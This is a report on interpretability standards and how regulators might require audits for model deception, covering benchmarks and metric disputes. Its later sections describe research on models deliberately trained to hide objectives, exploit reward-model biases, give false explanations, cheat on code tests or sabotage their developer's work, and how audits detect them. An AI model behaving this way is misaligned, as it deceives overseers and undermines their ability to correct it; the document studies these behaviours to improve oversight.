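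Adding hours on a clock works the same way and is easier to picture. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, and the matrix for a turn by θ has trace 2 cos θ. To add 5 and 9, one turns the hand forward by both, then back by each possible answer. Turning back by 2 hours returns the hand to where it started, so the trace is 2, the highest possible. Turning back by 3 hours leaves the hand 30 degrees away, so the trace is about 1.73.

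The evidence for this account looked strong. It predicted two patterns that explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only those patterns, the network's loss fell by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup exactly and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplies matrices. In their account, each neuron tracks where particular cards go. One of their example neurons helps to determine whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. It adds two numbers, one for each rearrangement:

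| Position | If the first rearrangement moves card 1 here | If the second moves the card here to position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose the first rearrangement moves card 1 to position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 5. The numbers are 2 and −2, which add up to zero, and the card has gone from 1 to 5. If the second had moved the card in position 3 instead, the sum would be 2, and the active neuron would indicate that card 1 went somewhere else. Sometimes the sum is negative when the card goes elsewhere, and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. The results of 25 such checks, one for each pair of positions, identify the combined rearrangement.

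Stander and colleagues also intervened on the network. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one rearrangement cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing the sign for both left it at 100%, as their account predicts. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had seen part of the same structure. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another. With four cards instead of five, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and every rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the solid. A neuron that responds to one corner's position therefore uses an entry of the matrix and also tracks where a single card went.

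To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. For about half of the networks, they could prove no minimum above 0%. Using the card-tracking account, they could prove no minimum above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor result is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices.

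They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the card-tracking explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions would therefore have supported a wrong explanation.

All three groups used the same task and network design but lacked an agreed test of whether an explanation is complete. A common test could have exposed the gaps in both accounts much sooner. However, a committee choosing a test in 2023 would quite possibly have chosen interventions, which were not strict enough.

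### One experiment, two scores

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute to argue that the field needs shared guidelines. They also describe a hypothetical audit in a hospital, where a model reads short patient descriptions and labels those with signs of a heart attack as urgent. Researchers replace the key symptoms in some descriptions so that the model stops giving the urgent label, then patch in activations from the original descriptions one component at a time. The researchers conclude that certain components do the medical reasoning.

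In this scenario the auditors fix the model version and random seeds, read the prompts, check that the altered descriptions are still fluent, and reproduce the main charts. They find no problems with any of these. But the researchers measured success by the probability of the word "urgent", and the auditors use the logit difference instead, the raw score for "urgent" minus the raw score for a non-urgent label. With this measure, several components that had looked important have almost no effect, or a negative one.

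Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the model has three possible answers, with these logits:

| Run | Urgent | Not urgent | Unclear | Probability of "urgent" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered description | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9% | −1 |
| Component A patched | 1 | 2 | 0 | 24% | −1 |
| Component B patched | 2 | 1 | 3 | 24% | +1 |

An answer's probability is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the total for all three answers. For "urgent" in the first row, that gives 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 7.4 + 20.1), or 9%. Patching component A lowers only the logit of "unclear". Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, "urgent" rises to 24%, but "not urgent" rises even more, to 67%. Patching component B moves the model from "not urgent" towards "urgent". The two components are equally important when measured by the probability of "urgent", but only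 B matters when measured by logit difference.

Lan and colleagues conclude that the hospital cannot rely on the study until the researchers repeat it with a better measure. They are right about component A, but the logit difference is also incomplete. It does not show that the model's most likely answer is still "unclear", at 67%, after the patch to component B. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used the logit difference for much of their benchmark, *MIB*, and concede that no such measure is perfect.

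Two competent teams could therefore disagree about component A even if neither made a mistake in the experiment. If a guideline asked both to report the two scores, readers would immediately see why they disagreed. Reporting both would take almost no extra work, because both scores come from the same run.

### What shared benchmarks have exposed

Many interpretability papers look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Testing a search method is hard because nobody knows the true circuits of an ordinary model. To address this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) whose circuits they knew in advance.

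For 85 of the networks, Gupta and colleagues started from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into a transformer. Tracr's networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained more ordinary networks to work in the same way. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network for responding as the known circuit would. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the answer. Without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit sometimes helped compute the answer.

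Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods, mainly on 16 of these models. Because the circuits were known, they could show that a method called ACDC was clearly better than one version of subnetwork probing, which an earlier comparison had left unclear. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching instead of measuring each one, did poorly in its basic form, but a more careful version was a strong competitor to ACDC. Each model performs a single task and so has too few features for superposition, which means the benchmark cannot test how well the methods handle superposition, one of the main difficulties in real language models.

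MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods on ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues chose four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four main tasks, including arithmetic, school science questions, and completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Anyone can submit a method to the public leaderboards, which score it on test examples that entrants can't see.

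One half of MIB is about finding circuits. Its basic measure is faithfulness:

Faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything disabled) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything disabled)

Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 4 in the full model, 0 in the disabled model and 3 in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.75. A circuit that omits a component hindering the model might have a difference of 5, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. That score is good if the aim is to find the helpful parts and bad if the aim is to describe what the model does. Earlier papers used "faithfulness" for both aims. Mueller and colleagues split it into two measures, which makes clear why the same circuit can score well on one and badly on the other.

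The scores separated the methods clearly. One measure was how closely a circuit matches the full model, where 0 is best. On the sentence task with Llama 3.1, the strongest methods scored about 0.01 and randomly chosen connections scored 0.74. Information flow routes, a method that does not test cause and effect, did worse than random, at 0.83. It usually beat random choice elsewhere, so a paper that reported only its better results could have hidden this failure.

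The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The method identifies the relevant part of an activation, and the researchers then replace that part with its value from another question and check whether the answer changes as it should. With Gemma 2 and simple questions about colours, a method that learns directions from labelled examples succeeded 77% of the time on average across layers, compared with 63% for selecting from the model's neurons and 51% for selecting from SAE features. The gap between neurons and SAE features was smaller on several other tasks, but across the benchmark SAE features were generally no better than neurons.

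In a competition held later in 2025, four teams submitted ten methods to the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report clear improvements, some of which came simply from averaging several existing methods. They also report that, on the sentence task, one new method matched the best with GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 with Qwen 2.5, where the best methods scored 0.01. If its developers had been free to choose the model, readers might never have learned about the poor result with Qwen 2.5.

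Only four teams entered the competition, but it is still good evidence against the view that any standard freezes methods. MIB fixes the tasks and the scoring, but researchers could enter methods developed after its release. SAEs, then the most popular technique for this purpose, also scored worse on MIB than simpler alternatives.

### When the benchmark is the problem

A benchmark can also become hard to replace. Once researchers expect its scores in every paper, they design methods to raise those scores, and anyone who replaces a bad measure loses comparisons with earlier work. The best place to look for this in interpretability is *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. They compared more than 200 SAEs and found that better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, did not reliably mean better performance in practice. That was a useful warning,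 and their suite became the standard way to compare SAEs.

Some of its own measures turned out to be faulty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them. One, called spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. The tester then removes the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

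Chanin checked this score on artificial data with 16,384 known features. He used the test bed from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which the two had built because they considered the existing benchmarks too noisy. He trained 35 SAEs on the data and also built a perfect dictionary from the true features. At the benchmark's normal setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. When the test removed 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

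A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation with true quality at its normal setting. On a real language model, when the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, as if training were making the SAEs worse.

Other measures were sound but too noisy for the decisions researchers use them to make. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with any confidence. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each version once would have reported a winner that was due to chance.

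The most reliable measure was a probing test based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose study was among the most critical of SAEs. SAEBench's maintainers added this test after the benchmark was published, so the benchmark was not frozen. Chanin had helped to build SAEBench, and he audited it 14 months after its release.

This is evidence that faulty measures can become standard, but not that methods have ossified. Nobody has yet shown that researchers kept using the two bad scores after the audit, or that they rejected a better SAE design because of them. SAEBench is voluntary, so anyone can stop reporting a score at any time. But if a regulation in 2025 had required a minimum score for spurious correlation removal, developers would still have to meet it, and some could do so with a worse dictionary.

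The choice of tasks has also hardened, though more mildly. The sentence about Mary and John appears in both MIB and InterpBench, largely because earlier researchers had studied it so much. Every team in the competition's circuit track submitted results for it on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, while only one submitted results for the science questions. Mueller and colleagues included two little-studied tasks in MIB because they recognise the danger of improving methods only on familiar ones, and they call it a "living benchmark". But it contains no long conversations or models that use tools, so a high rank on its leaderboard is weak evidence that a method would help with the incidents laboratories now investigate.

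### The case for starting guidelines now

Lan and colleagues propose something broader than a benchmark: a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of particular claims, much of which now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads. Users would turn recurring lessons into draft guidelines, argue over them with evidence, and revise them at any time. Professional auditors could then consult the guidelines and the arguments behind them. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent.

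Their main reason is that hospitals, banks and regulators cannot tell which interpretability claims to trust, so good findings go unused. They also think the task gets harder with delay, since the research may become too large and varied to organise.

Lan and colleagues expect critics to reply that it is too early for standards. They answer that they want to begin a process, not impose a finished framework, and that even imperfect drafts would reveal where researchers disagree. This works as long as the drafts stay among researchers. They say that nobody should adopt an audit system until people have tested and refined it, but they offer no way to prevent earlier adoption. Auditors preparing for Illinois in 2028 might well use the drafts anyway.

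Lan and colleagues answer the objection that methods change too fast by arguing that general approaches such as activation patching and steering will last, just as good programming habits have outlasted many programming tools. The record so far gives this some support, since random-network controls worked on saliency maps in 2018 and again on SAE description scores in 2025. Advice about controls and baselines seems to stay useful, but advice about a particular technique is at greater risk of becoming outdated. Lan and colleagues include some of the latter, such as how to check the features from sparse decomposition methods like SAEs.

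Lan and colleagues are least convincing in their reply about creativity. They promise that guidelines will be minimal and that the community will remove any that prove arbitrary, but their own examples already fill several pages. One example, that a circuit should contain no unnecessary components, is sensible but can go wrong. Networks often have backup components, as Lan and colleagues point out elsewhere. A researcher following the rule would delete these, leaving a smaller circuit that no longer describes the network correctly.

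An experienced researcher would see the problem and explain the exception, but an auditor with a checklist might not. Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be "Guides, not Doctrines". That is good advice to authors, but the history of the credit-denial form suggests that users under legal pressure don't always follow such advice.

The replies justify shared drafts, controls and reporting rules, but they don't show that early guidelines would be safe once audits or contracts depend on them.

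### Entering standards bodies early

Official committees will write standards whether or not interpretability researchers think the time is right. In a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon argued that AI researchers should take part in international standards bodies so that the standards would address the risks they cared about. The argument is stronger for slow bodies. If a committee revised its text every few months, a safety researcher could wait for a bad draft and then object. But when a text takes years to write and stays in force for three to five more, the people who shape the first draft have much more influence than those who comment later.

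Under CEN and CENELEC's faster procedure, a late comment may have to wait for the next version of a standard. If a standard for general-purpose models appeared in August 2027 with a five-year review, an interpretability researcher who missed the drafting might have to wait until 2032.

Weaker practices are also available to fill any gap. A committee that needs a section on explanations can already borrow from TS 6254, but it would have no comparable text on model internals. Without an interpretability researcher present, perhaps nobody would point out that SHAP values alone could satisfy the section.

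This is a good argument for researchers to attend, but it doesn't settle what they should ask for. A researcher who joined a committee in mid-2024 might well have proposed a clause requiring SAEs, with more authority than any other member. A request for simple baselines and random-network controls would have held up better.

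## Requirements that do not name a technique

A researcher who joins a standards committee and asks for baselines and controls still has to propose wording. The invented clause, "the developer shall report sparse autoencoder features related to deception", at least has a clear purpose, finding out whether a model deceives people. A committee could pursue that purpose with an outcome test, a state-of-the-art clause, a reporting rule, an expiring list of techniques, or guidelines that researchers keep revising.

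### Outcome tests with planted flaws

To score a search for deception, somebody has to know the right answer. Nobody knows it for an ordinary model, so researchers plant a flaw in one and see whether auditors can find it. A clause could say:

"The developer's audit team shall identify the flaw in at least 90% of the flawed test models that the regulator supplies, and shall report a flaw in no more than 1% of the sound ones."

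The team could use SAEs, probes, ordinary conversation or a method published last week, because only the score counts.

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, an "auditing game". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired its flaw. The model first learned about 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that end with film recommendations, from invented documents. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training.

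Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. SAEs also helped, but they had the advantage of being trained on the model's own activations and on the planted documents. Marks later said that semantic search of the training data had also worked well. With only four teams, the game can't show how much each tool contributed.

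AI agents can replay the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to finding it. The developers had used the same game to improve the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

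### Larger tests from 2026

*AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. An agent investigates a model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It uses a second AI to write many text fragments, which the model continues outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal what it hides in conversation.

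SAEs gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though three other tools reached 14 or 15. Another model had a planted habit of cheating on code tests. Its SAE features pointed to the related topic of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the habit. The result of an outcome test therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool.

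In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the two more carefully. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the rest.

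| Extra information for the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. It was the only tool in the table that helped whether or not the model was honest. Circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, did no better than having no tool, given margins of error of about two points. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. If an outcome test used only honest models, a tool could therefore get credit for a discovery that asking the model would also have produced.

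### How many test models are enough

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five versions of an internal Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the agent lost evidence from individual conversations when it summarised thousands of them.

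Catching three out of three is encouraging, but an auditor who catches only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. The auditor would have to catch 29 out of 29 to rule out a detection rate below 90% with the same confidence, and clear 299 sound models without a mistake to show a false alarm rate below 1%. A regulator could instead test on individual answers, which are much easier to collect, but a detector of deceptive answers might never reveal a hidden objective.

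### Whether success carries over to natural flaws

The main weakness of outcome tests is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, but how easily the interpretability tools found a quirk still depended strongly on which method had planted it.

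Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise. Training a new model on a flawed model's answers copied the quirk and made it harder to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. A regulator that tested a tool only on the usual planted flaws could easily overestimate how well it works.

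The error can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the *Pando* models, making them worse at conversation. They retrained 80 of them more gently with the same kind of hidden rule. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the network into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Zhong and colleagues had argued that tools which fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to manage real audits, but damage to the models may have caused some of those failures.

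Nobody can directly measure a detection rate for natural flaws, because nobody has a complete list of them. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, the model's habit of recognising tests, but it can't show how many others it missed. The best available precaution is to vary the test models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend building each quirk in several ways, and Wang and colleagues would also check that a test model still talks and reasons like the original. A pass would then be stronger evidence, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.

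### State-of-the-art clauses

A committee without test models could write:

"The developer shall look for deception with the best methods available at the time of the audit."

This duty changes as the field does, without an amendment. The best evidence that such open wording can still apply as technology changes comes from finance. Guidance from 2011 accommodated LIME and SHAP, and neural networks fell under a duty from the 1970s to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. These examples don't show that companies used the best methods.

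The developer first decides what "best" means. An auditor may question that choice, then a regulator, and perhaps years later a court. Each has a reason to look at what other companies do. Suppose four of five developers used SAEs last year. The fifth can use SAEs too and point to the other four, or it can use a newer method and defend it alone. If it chooses SAEs, all five have used them, and next year's auditor has stronger evidence that they are the accepted method. The clause then has much the same effect as one that names SAEs, except that there is no written SAE requirement for a committee to repeal.

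Attempts to clarify a vague duty can speed this up. The EU Code gives evaluators "appropriate" access to models without defining the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests three levels of access, based partly on what companies already do. It matches "best practice" to seeing only a model's outputs, "state of the art" to limited access to its internals, and "more innovative" processes to full access.

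Charnock and colleagues warn that these standards may change, but a compliance officer who wants a definite answer could easily copy the levels and leave out the warning. Relevance patching, the method that did best in *Pando*, needs gradients, which are included at the full access level. A company could then refuse evaluators this method on the grounds that it goes beyond the state of the art.

A standard's wording can reduce the problem. Requiring "the best interpretability method" would be a poor standard, because the best tools in *AuditBench* were not interpretability methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve". A better standard would require the best method for detecting deception and make the developer name the strongest alternative it rejected. If a public test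 later showed that the alternative was much better, the developer would have to switch to it or explain why not.

### Reporting rules

A reporting rule leaves the choice of method to the developer but makes it show enough for others to judge the result:

"The developer shall describe the data and every method it used to look for deception. It shall report the result of the same analysis on a model with random parameters, the score of the best method that uses only the model's outputs, and every search that found nothing."

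Each item guards against a mistake that researchers have already made. Testing on a random model would have revealed the weakness of SAE description scores. The comparison with a method that uses only outputs shows whether looking inside the model adds anything, which it often didn't in *Pando*. Orgad and colleagues would also ask whether a finding holds for other random seeds, and whether changing the supposed cause leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

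Without the last item, a developer could run twenty analyses and publish only the most reassuring one. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a clean result, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A reader who knew about the other nineteen would give the published result little weight.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that the circuit found in a model depends on several defensible choices, and that standardising any one of them doesn't remove the problem. A reporting rule could also require results for several reasonable combinations of these choices. Two measures of success, three ways of disabling a component and three cut-off points give 18 combinations. The finding that a component matters is fairly solid if it holds in 17 of them, but a developer should not base a safety argument on it if it holds in only four.

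MIAME is the best evidence that a reporting rule can outlast the methods in use when it began, and that such rules fail when nobody checks compliance. Searches that found nothing are especially easy to leave out of a report, because an outsider can't tell that they took place. Registering planned analyses with the auditor would help. So would automatic logs of what the audit team ran, though a determined developer could still experiment elsewhere first.

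### Annexes that expire

Some auditors will want a list of techniques whatever the experts advise. A committee can put one in an annex, separate from the main duty:

"Evidence about deception is acceptable if it comes from a method in Annex A or from any other method that scores at least as well on the test in Annex B. Each entry in Annex A lapses after 12 months unless its named owner repeats the test and renews the entry."

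To be listed, a method would have to beat both a linear probe and the best output-only method on test models its inventors had not seen. In mid-2024, SAEs would probably have failed this test for deception, but they could have entered another annex for methods that suggest hypotheses if they had passed a suitable test.

Letting developers use an equivalent method also makes renewal more worthwhile. In the worked example on the lifetime of rules, a one-year rule was worth 0.10 when the yearly chance of a better method was 30% and an outdated rule caused a loss of 2. If developers can use an equivalent method and that loss falls to 0.5, the same rule is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Renewal is then worthwhile as long as its burden is less than 0.55 a year.

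The evidence for end dates comes mostly from SHA-1, and even there NIST postponed its first deadline. Interpretability has no comparable experience yet.

An annex is most likely to fail through routine renewal. If the owner is short of staff in December, extending every entry for a year will look safer than leaving developers without an accepted method. The text therefore has to specify what happens when nobody acts. If entries stay until the owner removes them, the expiry date has little effect. If they lapse, developers need the Annex B test as a fallback, so somebody has to maintain the test even when the list is empty.

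When a method's automatic acceptance lapses, developers should still be free to use it. Researchers returned to studying single neurons after neglecting them for three years, and a ban would have made that harder.

### Guidelines under continuous revision

The lightest option is to refer to guidelines that researchers maintain themselves, perhaps on a platform like the one Lan and colleagues propose:

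"The developer shall follow the current community guidelines on evidence about deception, or explain each departure from them."

Anyone could propose a change, and the maintainers would publish numbered versions with the reasons for each. The developer and the auditor would agree on a version at the start of an audit, so that later changes would not affect it.

Recent advice on planting flaws in test models shows why it could be valuable to revise standards quickly. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into a test model's training made the flaw harder for interpretability tools to find, which suggested an easy way to build realistic tests. In July 2026 Szablewski and colleagues reported eight comparisons using activation oracles. Mixing made the flaw much harder to find in two comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other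 four. By October, Wang and colleagues were advising against mixing in chat data arbitrarily. A standard that had adopted the 2025 advice would have needed correcting within about a year, long before its first review.

Researchers sometimes revise shared tools, as they did with SAEBench, but nobody's licence depended on that benchmark. If the law refers to a guideline, every edit can change what companies have to do. Most people who know enough to edit it work for those companies or hope to, and a laboratory could assign three employees to the task while a university could spare nobody. Publishing conflicts of interest and limiting the votes from any one company would help.

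Old versions of a guideline can also stay in use. An auditor may turn version 12 into a checklist and still be using that checklist when version 30 appears, much as companies kept following NIST's password rules after NIST had dropped them.

### The verification problem

The strongest objection to all five forms is that, without a named technique, an official has to judge whether the evidence is any good, while the developer can choose whichever method makes its model look safest. An official with little training can check whether a developer reported SAE features. Developers may also submit different kinds of evidence that nobody can compare.

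Work by Orgad and colleagues supports the objection. They describe using interpretability to back up a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as a central challenge for regulation, "largely unsolved" even for models whose weights are public. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that behavioural tests can't rule out hidden objectives either, and that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. It points out that the AI Act expects human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no method for verifying that they do.

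Showing that a model has no flaw is harder than showing that it has one. If auditors find a flaw, anyone with access can repeat the conversation and see it. If they find nothing, the value of the result depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that an audit finds it 42% of the time, with no false alarms. Then 958 models pass, and 58 of them still have a hidden objective, so passing the audit only reduces the risk from 10% to 6%. With a detection rate of 90%, the remaining risk would be about 1%.

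The detection rate for natural flaws is uncertain. If it were 10% instead of 42%, the remaining risk would be 9%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sensibly proposes that when the evidence fits a range of values, the regulator should ask whether its decision is justified across the whole range. A release can go ahead if it would be acceptable at 9%. If it would be acceptable only at 6%, it needs a different kind of evidence or stronger safeguards, and more runs of the same audit won't settle whether to allow it.

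None of this supports naming a technique. An official who confirms that a report contains SAE features learns that the developer ran an SAE, but very little about deception. The reports would also be less comparable than they appear, since two SAEs trained on the same model can share less than a third of their features. A common set of test models makes developers easier to compare than a common technique does, because the scores measure the same thing.

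Test models also limit flattering choices, as long as the regulator keeps the models secret and changes them regularly. Reporting rules limit such choices less reliably, and a clause that only requires "state-of-the-art" methods hardly limits them.

The objection about skill is harder to answer. Treutlein and colleagues needed an experienced researcher to catch two of their three saboteurs. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) examines another danger, that AI-written audit reports will rely on internal evidence from a different case. A regulator could check its own reviewers for this by occasionally giving them evidence from the wrong model. If their conclusion stays the same, they were not using the evidence. But an agency with no specialists would have to hire some or pay an independent laboratory to design such checks. A checklist would cost less, but it would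 leave the agency no better able to tell whether a model is deceptive.

### The clause about deception, rewritten

| Form | What the developer must provide | If SAEs fall behind | Room for a flattering choice | Comparability | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | SAE features related to deception | It must keep using them | Large: seeds, labels, layers | Mostly superficial | Little |
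| Outcome test | A score on secret test models | It can switch at once | Small if the models change | High | Much, to build the models |
| State-of-the-art clause | Results from the best method available | It should switch, but may copy others | Large | Low | Much, to judge "best" |
| Reporting rule | Methods, controls, baselines and failed searches | It can switch and must show the comparison | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, to read the reports |
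| Expiring annex | Results from a listed or equivalent method | Their entry lapses within 12 months unless the owner renews it | Moderate | Moderate | Much, for the owner |
| Living guidelines | Compliance, or reasons for departing | Maintainers can change the advice quickly | Moderate | Depends on the version | Much, for maintainers |

The forms can work together. For deception, an outcome test and a reporting rule make the best pair, because the test shows how well a method finds known flaws, and the report shows what the developer did with it on the real model:

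"The developer may search for deception by any method. It must report that method's score on the regulator's current test models, next to the score of the best method that uses only outputs. It must also list every search of its own model, including those that found nothing."

A developer could comply by using sparse autoencoders this year and a different method the next. The regulator would need a fresh supply of test models, built in several ways and including some without flaws. It would have to budget for this recurring expense before the requirement took effect.
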